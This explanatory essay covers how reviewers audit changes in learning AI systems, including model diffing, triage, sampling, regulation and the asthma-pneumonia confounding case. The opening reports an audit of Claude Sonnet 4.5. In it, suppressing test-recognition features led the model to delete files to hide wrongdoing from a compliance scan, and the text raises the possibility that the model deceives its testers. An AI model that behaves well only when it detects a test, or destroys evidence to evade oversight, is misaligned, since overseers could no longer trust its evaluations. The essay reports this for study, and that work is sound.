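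In one scenario, the model works for a company and has been passing its techniques to students. A compliance scan is about to uncover this, but during a maintenance window the model could delete the files without leaving a trace. Sonnet 4.5 normally refused to delete them, without mentioning a test. With one of the patterns suppressed, it did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. This suggests that recognising a test can affect what the model does even when it doesn't mention one. But the model deleted the files without reasoning about whether it should, which is unusual. Anthropic notes that the suppression may instead have made it reason less well.

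The effect of suppression varied between tests. In 50 scenarios about sabotaging research, it raised the number of misaligned actions from zero to one or a few, while Sonnet 4 took such actions in more than 40% of the scenarios. In scenarios about financial crime, the number stayed at zero. The early version of Sonnet 4.5 was more sensitive to suppression, and suppressing some of the patterns raised its rate above Sonnet 4's on the temptation scenarios.

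The audit gives good evidence that the model became better at recognising tests during training, and that this partly explains its perfect score. Reviewers should therefore expect the score to overstate how well the model behaves in situations that don't look like tests. The audit also suggests that recognition isn't the whole explanation, because the final version resisted suppression better than the early one. The comparison with Sonnet 4 on the 100 scenarios is only weak support, since 8 or 9 cases and 11 cases are too close to tell apart. The research scenarios show a much clearer improvement.

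This result does not establish how often the model would misbehave in real use. The 8–9% figure could be too low if suppression left some recognition in place, or too high if it damaged something else. Some of the patterns might also combine recognising tests with behaving ethically. Anthropic thought this unlikely, because neither the sentences nor the feature examples mention good or bad conduct, but could not rule it out. The audit also did not establish why recognition improves behaviour. The model might be deceiving its testers, or a scenario that looks like a test might just remind it of its principles.

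Suppression is artificial, so the researchers also looked for the effect without it. They ran the early version ten times on each of the 100 scenarios and checked whether the four features were stronger when it behaved well. The features were only slightly stronger, so they explain a small part of the model's behaviour.

Anthropic released the model, called for more realistic tests, and recommended that audits of a model's internals become a standard part of testing before release. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Sonnet 5 (June 2026) has no section on model diffing, but it uses one of the patterns from the 2025 audit, along with two others, to measure whether the model recognizes tests. These measurements could distinguish real use from fully invented scenarios, but not from scenarios that Anthropic had built out of real work sessions, which suggests that building tests this way makes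 them more realistic.

### Why a label is a hypothesis

A feature's label is a guess based on examples. A language model, or sometimes a person, reads the passages where the feature is strongest and names what they have in common, but the network may be responding to something else those passages share.

In the Sonnet 4.5 lists, the feature that rose most on the financial crime scenarios is labeled "Sexual/NSFW roleplay", a label written by a person. Perhaps the feature responds to roleplay in general, and the roleplay in the examples was mostly sexual. It seems unlikely that the model came to see embezzlement as sexual, so a reviewer who took the label literally would worry about the wrong thing.

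Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, and the model may not use the feature for anything. Barez and colleagues give an example in which researchers find a feature for confessing past faults when they examine a retrained model, but not when they examine the original. This doesn't show that the retrained model uses the feature when it answers, or that the original can't represent the same thing.

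Researchers check a feature's label by *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a multiple of the feature's pattern in the activations while the model writes. If the label is right, the behaviour it names should become more or less common, and other behaviour should stay roughly the same. The random features in the Sonnet 4.5 audit show why researchers need a control, since steering strongly in any direction can change what a model writes.

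Researchers tested several features found by Anthropic's diff tool this way. One, labeled "copyright refusal", existed in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B but not in a DeepSeek model. When they suppressed it, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" but got most of them wrong. When they amplified it, the model refused to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, claiming the recipe was under copyright. The second result is more useful for checking the label, because a general refusal feature would also have stopped the lyrics but probably wouldn't have made the model cite copyright when asked for a sandwich recipe.

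Amplifying a feature labelled "American exceptionalism" in Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct made the model assert that the United States is superior, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The feature can therefore produce this behaviour, but the test gives no evidence that it shapes the model's normal answers. A reviewer deciding whether to accept a model would want to know this, so a change record should include the results of both amplifying and suppressing a feature, along with the control.

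Researchers can track a behaviour that people already worry about, such as a gradual fall in refusals, without the dictionary. Barez and colleagues describe how to make a pattern for refusal by averaging the activations on prompts that a model refuses and subtracting the average on prompts that it answers. A developer can measure how strongly new activations match this pattern throughout retraining. Steering with the pattern strongly affects refusals. This method does not detect changes that nobody thought to measure.

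### How reliable the lists are

Some crosscoders show differences that don't exist. Early ones kept the number of active features small by penalizing their total strength. This penalty could shrink an entry's pattern for the old version to zero when the concept was only a little weaker there, which made an old concept look new. Barez and colleagues report that a newer design, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. Retraining can also change the pattern that represents a concept, and current methods can't distinguish a concept with a new pattern from a new concept.

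Reserving dictionary entries for each model, as Jiralerspong and Bricken do, finds more real differences and usually more false ones. They measured this on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one of the two simulated models. Their crosscoder recovered more of the 102 than the standard design did, but it also listed more shared concepts as exclusive to one model and more features that matched no concept at all. They argue that this is acceptable in a safety audit because missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one, but that holds only while people have time to check. One of their comparisons used a dictionary of 131,072 entries. Reading 5% of them, about 6,500, would take about 109 hours at a minute each.

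Anthropic says that its tool can list thousands of features from one comparison and that only a small fraction may matter for safety. In five runs of the comparison, the researchers found the American exceptionalism feature four times and a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, in the Chinese company Alibaba's model Qwen3-8B, all five times. The tool finds these features fairly consistently, but they are large differences between models from two countries, and the test can't show how many other features the tool missed every time. The researchers had not yet tried the tool on leading models. Anthropic suggests that the tool might have caught the flattery that OpenAI's GPT-4o picked up in an update in April 2025, but nobody has tested that.

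A much simpler method may do as well for some purposes. In *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. In the simpler method, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, and a program groups similar descriptions and summarises each group in one sentence. They compared this with a method that uses a sparse autoencoder to find features that are more common in one model's answers. They then tested each sentence on 500 new prompts, measuring how often the behaviour appeared and, when it did, how often it was in the model the sentence named.

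The two methods did about equally well on both questions, but the simple one produced more useful descriptions. For two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it found that the newer one used tables to organise information, while the autoencoder method found more vertical bars and hyphens, the characters that make up a table. A count confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. In another pair, only the simple method detected that retraining had cut the average answer from 496 tokens to 68.

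Both methods in the comparison used only the models' answers. The autoencoder was attached to a separate model that read those answers, so the comparison isn't evidence against looking inside the models being studied. It does suggest that a developer should start with the method that takes fewer resources, then look inside the model for changes the answers don't reveal.

Any method that starts from ordinary prompts has trouble with rare behaviour. One model had been trained on risky financial advice, and both methods found that it gave harmful advice. The sentence describing this identified the right model every time, but the behaviour appeared in only 17 of the 500 new pairs (3.4%). A list sorted by frequency would put it well below the shorter answers.

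Google DeepMind tested its agents on differences it had planted between models. When the two models were identical, the agents seldom reported a difference. When one model followed a hidden rule, such as never using the letter "e" if the prompt contained quotation marks, they often worked out part or all of it. They were better at identifying the changed behaviour than the conditions that triggered it. In one test, a model changed the indentation of its Python code only if the prompt mentioned an animal, and the agent noticed the change in indentation but not its connection to animals. A reviewer could easily accept a behaviour that looks harmless in general without learning when it occurs.

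For subtle changes, the agents that could compare both versions almost always did better than a similar agent that could question only the new one. In the indentation test, the agent with only the new version reported that the model called all the dogs and cats in its stories "Barnaby". This may well be true, but it had nothing to do with the planted change.

The agents failed most clearly on a version of Google's Gemma 2 that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman, for example when somebody asks what to wear to a wedding. The agents never found this assumption. They reported that the retrained model gave shorter answers, used less formatting, and no longer said that it was an AI before responding to safety-critical questions. The team checked some of these differences, and they seemed real. Google DeepMind blames the test model, because the training had damaged it in ways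 that were easier to notice than the planted assumption.

That may be right, but reviewers can face the same problem, because ordinary retraining also changes many things at once and a harmful change can go unnoticed behind more obvious ones. Kempf and colleagues tested both of their methods on a Gemma 2 model with the same planted assumption, and both missed it too. When they looked into why, they found that few of their prompts gave the model a chance to show the assumption, and that it seldom did even then. They think a method with access to the model's internals might have found it.

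Other planted behaviours are easier to find than real ones would be. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models, each trained on a single narrow subject. Averaging the change in activations over just the first five tokens of random web pages was often enough to reveal the subject. Training a model on false facts about baking shifted it towards words like "culinary", even on pages unrelated to food. An agent that saw these traces identified details of the training over 30 times better than one that could only chat with the models.

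Adding unrelated text to the training data removed most of the traces, and real retraining usually uses varied data. Success on narrowly trained models is therefore weak evidence that a method would work on a real update. Kocher and colleagues made their test harder by adding up to twice as much ordinary text as text on the planted subject, and their lists still contained more relevant words than the older method's.

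All of these methods can find only differences that appear with the texts or questions they use, so a change record for a retrained network should include those texts or questions alongside the list of differences. If the list has nothing about medical advice, the reviewer needs to know whether anyone asked the two versions a medical question.

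## Choosing which changes a person examines

Systems that learn continuously can propose far more changes than their reviewers have time to examine, even when each change is well documented. Somebody therefore has to decide which changes people review and what happens to the rest.

### Review capacity

The most detailed figures on this problem come from software. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked them to double their output with AI. Developers there submit code as pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague normally reads before they become part of the product. By the end of the study, there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer had about twice as many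 pull requests.

The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. The share that AI programs reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. An approval without comment doesn't prove neglect, since a reviewer may read code closely and have nothing to add. Still, He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up mainly by letting changes bypass its human reviewers.

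The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, though they note that reversals miss faults that nobody has noticed yet.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports review rates for public code projects run by AI developers and other large organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. For contributors who ran fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, to below 30%. Pull requests written with AI were reviewed less often overall, but the gap disappeared when the figures were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific people account for much of the gap.

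I would expect the same squeeze wherever a machine proposes and a person approves, but the exact numbers won't carry over to learned changes.

A typical pull request at the company was 61 lines by April 2026, while a graph link is a single line, so a reviewer can read many more links in an hour. But a developer can explain what a pull request is for, and faulty code often fails a test. NELL's belief about internet cookies had no author who could explain it, and it didn't cause any program to crash. A steady rate of reversals is therefore less reassuring for learned structure than for code.

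### A triage rule

*Triage* means sorting candidate changes by risk to decide how much human attention each one gets. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that 25% of the developers surveyed used AI to prioritise their attention between changes.

Some graph systems sort candidates automatically too. Zhang and colleagues describe KARMA, a system for biomedical graphs, which accepts a candidate if its combined quality scores reach a threshold. If the candidate conflicts with the graph, KARMA may reject it or send it to an expert. Quality scores and conflicts both help to estimate how likely a candidate is to be wrong. A triage rule also needs to take account of the harm a wrong one would do, as in this example:

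1. Score the severity of the harm if the system relies on the change and it is wrong: 1 for an inconvenience, 10 for a costly mistake, 100 for an injury.
2. Count the consequences that could do this harm, using the consequence diff. For a lesson stored as text, count the saved cases in which the system's answer changes.
3. Check whether reviewers have judged this kind of change before, with the same relation and the same type of source. If they haven't, put the chance of error at 0.5, whatever the system's confidence.
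4. If they have, use their record. If they rejected 12 of the last 100 such links, the chance of error is 0.12. Adjust it for the system's confidence only if past confidence scores matched how often the links were right.
5. Multiply severity, number of consequences and chance of error, and sort the candidates by the result.
6. Send any change that would be hard to undo to a person, whatever its score.

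The invented link that makes torvamine a Group B sedative has a confidence of 0.91, so at face value its chance of error is 0.09. It adds nine permissions and removes the need for a doctor's approval. These ten consequences could injure a patient, so the severity is 100 and the link scores 0.09 × 10 × 100 = 90. If the system also proposes, with a confidence of 0.55, that the hospital canteen closes at eight, that link has one consequence and a severity of 1, so it scores 0.45. A queue that starts with the lowest confidence puts the canteen link first, although the torvamine link scores 200 times higher. If the system has never classified a drug from a journal article before, step 3 raises the torvamine link's score to 500.

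These scores are useful only for ranking, because the severity scale is a matter of judgment and the other numbers are rough. Multiplying them also lets thousands of trivial consequences outrank one that could kill somebody. A hospital would probably want a person to read every change with a severity of 100 and use the scores to choose among the rest.

Confidence scores have other weaknesses as a guide to what to review. A system can be most confident about errors that fit a pattern it has learned, as with NELL's basketball rule. Reviewers who start with the lowest-confidence candidates reach such errors last, if at all. They may also spend time on candidates that would have had little effect, since many systems ignore anything below a confidence threshold. A score supplied by a language model may also be unrelated to what it is supposed to measure.

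### Letting easily undone changes through

In *Recoverability and Verifier Strength*, Wang and Qi (2026) found a score of this kind on their own platform at the software company Uniphore. The platform improves its agents automatically by reading records of their work, proposing changes to fix failures, and having an automated judge decide whether each change goes live. In October 2026, they proposed a rule for which of these changes can skip human review.

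Under their rule, a change can go live without a person's approval if it meets two conditions. The platform must have kept the old version, so that restoring it undoes the change. Somebody must also have measured how well the automated judge agrees with a trusted reference, and found the agreement high enough. If either condition fails, a person has to sign off.

They measure agreement with the *Matthews correlation*, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for a judge that always gives the same answer. Ordinary accuracy can be high even when a judge is useless. For example, if 90% of the proposals are good, a judge that approves everything is 90% accurate.

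On Wang and Qi's platform, changes to an agent's instructions, tool definitions and skills can go live automatically, but changes to a model's weights need human sign-off. Sign-off is needed because the judge, a language model that scores the training data before retraining, can be unreliable. Retraining itself can be undone, since the platform keeps the previous weights and can switch back to them. The judge was supposed to give a lower score when a few tasks supplied most of the examples. In one test, it gave 0.250 in all 40 runs, however unbalanced the data were, and it gave the same score when Wang and Qi removed every mention of balance from its prompt. Two larger models did respond to the imbalance in the same data. In all, 9 of 37 configurations produced a constant score, and none reported an error. Removing the property that a judge is supposed to assess, then checking whether its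 score changes, takes little effort and would work for confidence scores too.

Wang and Qi also tested how well changes can be undone, on simulated airline customer-service tasks. When they restored an agent's saved instructions, its behaviour returned to normal, apart from the usual variation between runs. When they had a model write new instructions to reverse the change without seeing the old ones, about 16% of tasks had a different outcome from before, beyond that variation.

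Even when a change is fully reversed, some of its effects remain. For example, restoring the old instructions doesn't restore a booking that the agent cancelled by mistake. While the changes were live, they altered the outcome of 17% of tasks beyond normal variation. Twenty outcomes went from success to failure and eighteen went from failure to success, so the average success rate hardly moved.

The experiments tested only changes to instructions, so the verdicts on skills, tools and weights are based on the reasoning behind the rule. Wang and Qi give no general threshold for how good a judge must be, because the right threshold depends on the platform.

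A more serious difficulty is that a judge may reliably assess one effect of a change but miss another. The software-repair strategies in Shao and colleagues' coding agent made it refuse fewer harmful requests. These strategies were plain text and easy to delete, and a judge that was excellent at recognising better software repairs could have approved them. So a change should skip human review only if the judge measures the harms the change could plausibly cause, as well as the intended improvement.

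Reviewers can't accept some of a retrained network's new features and reject others, as they can with links, so they must accept or reject the whole weight update. They use triage to decide which differences to examine first, and one bad difference may be enough to reject the update.

### Sampling the changes nobody reads

Any triage rule will rank some harmful changes too low. Reviewers can estimate how many by reading a random sample of the changes they would otherwise skip.

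Suppose a company's agents propose 5,000 changes in a week. The reviewers have 30 hours between them and need two minutes for each change, so they can read 900. They read the 600 riskiest, then 300 drawn at random from the other 4,400, and find nothing harmful in the 300.

If a share p of the 4,400 is harmful, the chance of finding none in the sample is about

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If about 1% of the changes were harmful, a sample of 300 would have a 5% chance of containing none of them. A higher rate would make a clean sample even less likely, so 1% is called the 95% upper bound. A common shortcut for this bound is 3/n for a clean sample of n changes, here 3/300. One per cent of 4,400 is 44, so anywhere from zero to about 44 harmful changes may remain among the 4,100 that nobody read.

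Suppose the reviewers found 30 harmful changes among the 600 riskiest and none in the random sample. Triage could still have missed more than half of the harmful changes. If 44 remain, it caught only 30 of 74.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The reviewers miss nothing. If their miss rate is one half, the bound doubles to 2%, or 88 changes.
- Every one of the 4,400 has the same chance of selection. Reading whole sessions is quicker, but errors from one session tend to come together, so 300 changes from ten sessions reveal less than 300 drawn separately.
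- Each change is harmful or harmless by itself. The sample can't reveal two links that do harm only in combination.
- The reviewers decide what counts as harmful before they start, and apply it in the same way throughout.

Wang and Qi give an example of how much grouped errors can matter. Their airline judge wrongly approved four runs, all of the same task. The upper bound on its rate of wrong approvals is about 20% if the runs are counted separately, but about 37% if tasks are counted instead. By the same logic as the 3/n shortcut, they calculate that it would take about 59 separate tasks with no wrong approvals to show that the rate is 5% or less.

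If the reviewers find one harmful change in the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%, or 70 changes. They should then look for similar changes among the unread ones and work out why triage ranked the harmful one so low. This is easier if they read the sample before the system starts using the 4,400 changes, because they can still hold the whole batch.

To show in a single week that no more than ten of the 4,400 changes are harmful, the reviewers would have to read over a thousand and find no harmful ones. Ten weeks in a row without finding a harmful change would reduce the upper bound to 3/3,000, or about four harmful changes a week, but only if the agents, their sources and the triage rule stayed much the same.

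### Change plans for medical devices in the United States

Regulators can't examine every product update either. The US Food and Drug Administration normally requires a new application before a company makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. Under a 2022 law, the company can instead get some changes cleared in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*.

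The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes what such a plan should contain for a device that uses AI. The plan should list the specific changes the company intends to make, explain how the company will develop each one and test it against pass marks set beforehand, and assess the benefits and risks. The FDA's August 2025 edition, now the final guidance, keeps these three parts.

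Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the listed changes without a new application, provided it follows the testing procedure. The 2024 text gives three kinds of change that may qualify: retraining a model on new data to improve its performance, letting it take the same kind of input from other equipment, and adapting it to a particular group among the patients it already serves. The device's intended use must stay the same. The FDA will also consider plans for updates that software makes automatically, and suggests that companies set clear limits on these updates.

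A significant change that isn't in the plan needs a new application. A planned change probably needs one too if the company departs from the agreed tests, for instance by checking the results against a different reference standard.

The FDA gives a hypothetical example of how it would treat an ability that software learned unexpectedly. A company's patient-monitoring software sounds an alarm when a patient in intensive care becomes unstable. The company retrains it, and tests show the same sensitivity and false-alarm rate as before. But the company notices that the new version can also predict instability, and wants to add this to the device's approved uses. The company's plan for changing the software contains no method for testing predictions, so it must apply to the FDA again.

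In the example, neither of the two planned measures showed the new ability, and the company learned of it only because somebody noticed. The company also wants to advertise what the software has learned. It is less clear what would happen if a company kept quiet about a new ability or never discovered it.

Most makers of AI-enabled devices don't use these plans, according to a study covering 2023 to 2025 described in RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on how to regulate devices that use generative AI. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes to assess risk by how independently a device acts and how consequential a wrong output would be. The second criterion is close to severity in the triage rule, but the FDA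 would apply it to whole devices.

### Substantial modification in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has a similar process for "high-risk" AI, which includes many programs used in hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Before selling such a system, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, data quality, human oversight and other matters. Providers carry out many of these assessments themselves, whereas the FDA reviews a company's change plan before authorising it.

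A *substantial modification* requires a new assessment. Article 3 defines the term as a change, made after the system is on the market or in use, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment. The change must also affect the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk AI or alter its intended purpose.

Article 43 permits some learned changes in advance. If a system continues to learn in use, changes to it and its performance do not count as substantial modifications when the provider determined them beforehand and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The provider must also document how the system will continue to comply as it changes.

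An unforeseen learned change therefore doesn't always require a new assessment. Suppose a program that ranks job applicants learns to associate gaps in employment with poor performance, which its provider did not plan for. The provider would need to assess the program again only if the change affected its intended purpose or its compliance with the Act. For example, the program may no longer comply if it becomes much less accurate for people who have taken parental leave. The provider might also argue that its plan for regular retraining already covered the change, so a vague plan could leave a lot of room for dispute.

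The provider can apply this test only to changes it knows about. If the program uses what it learns immediately, it may rank thousands of applicants before anyone notices the association. With a review gate, the provider can find the association before the program uses it, provided that triage or the random sample selects it for review.

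## Judging whether a learned association is true and safe to use

After triage selects a change for review, the reviewer has to decide whether the learned association is true and whether the system should act on it. An association can describe the data correctly and still be dangerous to use. The best-known example comes from a 1990s project that tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die.

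### The asthma rule

Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients could safely recover at home. In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, they compared eight learning methods on the records of 14,199 patients in 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients had died. The methods included a neural network, logistic regression (a standard statistical method that gives each characteristic of a patient a weight), and a program that learned rules such as "if systolic blood pressure is below 60, predict death".

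The rule-learning program produced a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. Rich Caruana, who worked on the neural network, described this in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017). The team's doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but they thought the pattern was probably real. People with asthma watch their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals treat them as urgent cases, often in intensive care. As a result, they died less often than other patients. A model that had learned the rule might therefore send home asthma patients who badly needed hospital care.

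*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the team assumed its most accurate models, the neural networks, had also learned that asthma lowers the risk. The team could have corrected this, for example by retraining without the asthma patients, but decided against the networks because nobody could read them to find out what else needed correcting. For instance, pregnant women might also get unusually intensive treatment, and a network could have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The team instead chose readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but the team could correct it by changing one weight.

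This caution probably sacrificed less accuracy than the story suggests. Caruana and colleagues compare models by the chance that a model rates a random patient who did badly as higher risk than a random patient who did well. On one set of patients, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. But *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005) reports that the rule learner scored 0.85 on the same patients, too close to the network's score to tell the two apart. On the 14,199 patients, all eight methods had error rates within one percentage point of each other.

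The 1997 comparison lists asthma as an input but doesn't mention the rule, so the story depends on Caruana's later accounts, which don't describe any test of the doctors' explanation.

### What a readable model showed later

In 2015, Caruana and colleagues trained a *generalised additive model* on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate score for each characteristic:

risk score = baseline + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

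Each f is a graph that a doctor can look at and change without altering the others. The model also had ten terms for pairs of characteristics, such as age and cancer. It scored 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843.

The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the earlier team had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients also got earlier and more intensive care, and recommended investigating before anyone used the model. These findings support the 1990s decision, since the neural networks had probably learned the same patterns.

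Other graphs had different problems. Risk jumped at age 67, perhaps because retirement had changed people's health insurance, and again at 86, perhaps because doctors treated very old patients differently. It fell above 100, where there were very few patients. The graph for heart rate had an odd shape because 91% of patients had a rate recorded as zero. The database used zero for both normal and missing rates. It contained no rates between 40 and 120, so a reviewer who looked up the risk at 80 beats a minute would find a value that wasn't based on data from patients with that heart rate.

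Caruana told the North Carolina Medical Journal that every model trained on medical data has learned about half a dozen things that are true in the data but wrong for the intended use. This is an experienced researcher's impression rather than a count, but the pneumonia model is consistent with it.

### How a dangerous condition can look protective

Suppose that hospitals treat 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma and 1,000 without. All the numbers are invented.

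| | Asthma | No asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Death rate with intensive care | 6% | 4% |
| Death rate with ordinary care | 20% | 12% |
| Share who get intensive care | 90% | 10% |
| Overall death rate | 7.4% | 11.2% |

The overall rate is an average of the two death rates, weighted by how many patients get each kind of care:

asthma: 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 20% = 7.4%

no asthma: 0.1 × 4% + 0.9 × 12% = 11.2%

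Asthma patients die more often than other patients with either kind of care, but their overall death rate is lower because most of them get the better kind. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. A reviewer can adjust for the difference in care by calculating both groups' death rates with the same mix. If only 10% of the asthma patients got intensive care, as in the other group, 18.6% of them would die, compared with 11.2% of the other patients.

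People often call this problem confounding, because the effect of the care gets mixed up with the effect of asthma. Strictly, a confounder causes both of the things being compared, whereas here the care is partly a result of having asthma, but this distinction doesn't make the mistake any less dangerous.

If the hospitals adopt a model that has learned only the overall rates, and it moves every asthma patient to ordinary care, the death rate among asthma patients rises to 20%, so 200 of them die instead of 74. The hospitals can give the 900 freed places in intensive care to other patients, but this prevents fewer deaths because intensive care lowers their death rate by only 8 percentage points, compared with 14 for asthma patients. The change prevents 72 deaths among the other patients but causes 126 more among asthma patients, so 54 more patients die overall.

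The model's prediction was accurate until the hospitals acted on it. If they later retrained the model on the new records, it would learn that asthma is dangerous, but only because patients with asthma had died.

The calculation assumes that patients who get intensive care are otherwise like those who don't. In real hospitals they are usually sicker, which makes intensive care look less effective than it is, so splitting the records by type of care may not reveal the true risk. Sometimes the records can't be split at all, because every patient got the same care. Caruana's example is a hospital that gives aspirin to every patient with certain heart conditions, so we can't tell from its records what would happen without it. Similarly, if every asthma patient got intensive care, no model could learn the 20% figure from the records.

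### Questions for the reviewer

The asthma case suggests six questions, in an order that starts with what the evidence shows and ends with what happens if the system uses it:

1. Is the link described correctly?
2. Is its evidence independent?
3. Is it causal?
4. Where does it hold?
5. What will the system do with it?
6. Who bears the cost if it is wrong?

The description "asthma lowers the risk of death" claims more than the records show. A more accurate one is that among adults admitted to these hospitals in 1987 and 1988, those with asthma died there less often, given the care they received. This wording makes the problem easier to notice, because the records include nobody who stayed at home. Researchers make the same mistake in published papers. *Significant association between asthma and a lower risk of mortality*, which combines studies of COVID-19 patients in Spain, found that the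 odds of death were 22% lower for people with asthma. It then states that asthma "reduced the risk of death by 22%", although the studies were observational and a fall in odds isn't the same as a fall in risk. The description of a feature inside a neural network is its label, which needs a steering test before anyone relies on it.

The rule learner, logistic regression and the 2015 model all found the asthma link, but they learned it from the records of one project. Their agreement confirms that the pattern is in those records, but it is not independent evidence about asthma itself. Testing the link on new patients gives better evidence. *A prediction rule to identify low-risk patients with community-acquired pneumonia* (1997) derived a risk score from 14,199 hospital patients, then checked it on 38,039 others and on a group of 2,287 that included people treated at home. Even a test on new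 patients may not show what causes a link, because hospitals with the same practices will produce the same misleading pattern.

A reviewer can list the possible explanations for an association and work out what each one predicts. If access to intensive care fully explains the asthma link, the link should disappear among patients who are all in intensive care. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* studied such patients, all with severe sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Within 28 days, 21.6% of those with stable asthma had died, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. Access to intensive care may therefore not be the whole explanation. But sepsis isn't pneumonia, only 125 of the patients had stable asthma, and these raw figures aren't adjusted for differences such as age. Age could matter a lot, since *Severity and outcomes of community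 acquired pneumonia in asthmatic patients* (Terraneo, Polverino and colleagues, 2014) found that pneumonia patients with asthma were younger than the others and did about equally well.

Sending patients home at random would settle the matter, but Cooper and colleagues explained in 1997 that it would be unethical. They suggested instead randomising which doctors see the model's advice, then comparing how the two groups' patients do. Their 2005 paper mentions a controlled trial with 1,743 patients in which giving doctors a model's predictions reduced the use of hospital resources without harming patients. A trial like this tests the advice as a whole, so it could still miss harm to a small group of patients.

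A link may hold only for some people. In the Spanish studies, asthma was associated with lower odds of death among patients aged 60 and over, but not with any clear difference among younger ones. If the jump in pneumonia risk at 67 does come from retirement and American health insurance, it may not exist in a country that pays for health care differently. The pneumonia records also included no children and nobody treated at home, so they can't support a link for either group.

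Caruana points out that an insurance company can rightly use the asthma link to forecast deaths, but a hospital would be wrong to use it to decide whom to admit. In the invented example, 7.4% is the correct forecast as long as hospitals keep treating asthma patients the same way, but the admission decision changes that treatment. The reviewer should therefore ask whether the system's own actions could remove the conditions that made the link true. The same question applies to Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, whose memory linked refunds with good ratings. Refunds may well have pleased customers who had a reason to ask for one, but that doesn't justify offering them to everybody.

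*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes a program that learned rules for identifying low-risk pneumonia patients and could count some mistakes as worse than others. If the program wrongly calls a patient low risk, the patient may die at home; if it wrongly calls one high risk, the hospital pays for an unnecessary stay. When both mistakes counted equally, the program called 99% of the test patients low risk, and nearly 10% of those had died. When a wrong "low risk" counted 30 times as much, it called 35% low risk, and 1% of those had died. That was the death rate the doctors wanted, although overall accuracy fell from 90% to 45%. The 1% is an average, so the reviewer still needs to check whether the deaths fall mainly on one group, such as people with asthma.

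### The possible verdicts

The answers lead to one of five verdicts.

| Verdict | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The evidence is good enough for the intended use | An insurer uses the asthma link to forecast deaths |
| Narrow the scope | The link is sound for only some people or uses | A hospital uses the link in forecasts but blocks it in admission decisions |
| Edit | The reviewer knows how to correct the link | A doctor changes the weight for asthma from protective to harmful |
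| Hold for evidence | A feasible test could settle the question, and waiting does little harm | The link for chest pain waits until somebody compares patients who got similar care |
| Reject | The link is false, or nobody can make it safe for the intended use | The pneumonia team decides against the neural network |

Narrowing the scope of a learned association works only if the system applies the limit. If the association is a link in a graph, a program can block its use outside that scope. In an agent's memory, the limit is more text, which the language model may not follow. A neural network has no field in which to record a limit.

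A reviewer's edit can also be wrong, so somebody should check it like any other candidate change. Caruana warns, for example, that deleting the asthma variable doesn't solve the problem. When developers remove a variable and retrain the model, related variables can take over its role. The model might learn the same pattern from wheezing, where a reviewer would be less likely to notice it.

A change put on hold needs a named test and a date for the next decision. Otherwise, holding it amounts to rejecting it without anyone deciding to.

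### Editing a model with GAM Changer

In *Interpretability, Then What?*, Wang, Kale and colleagues (2022) worked with physicians to build GAM Changer, a tool for editing models like the one from 2015. The user selects part of the graph for one characteristic and can flatten it, draw a straight line across it, make it rise steadily or set it to zero. The tool immediately recalculates the model's accuracy, for everyone or for a chosen group, and shows what the affected patients have in common. It also keeps a history of edits with the user's reasons, and prompts the user to confirm every edit before saving the model.

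The researchers worked with a physician to edit the pneumonia model using the tool. They set the effect of asthma to zero, which they call a conservative edit because asthma patients' true risk may be above average. In the invented example, a model that treated asthma patients like everyone else would put their risk at 11.2%, but their risk with ordinary care would be 20%.

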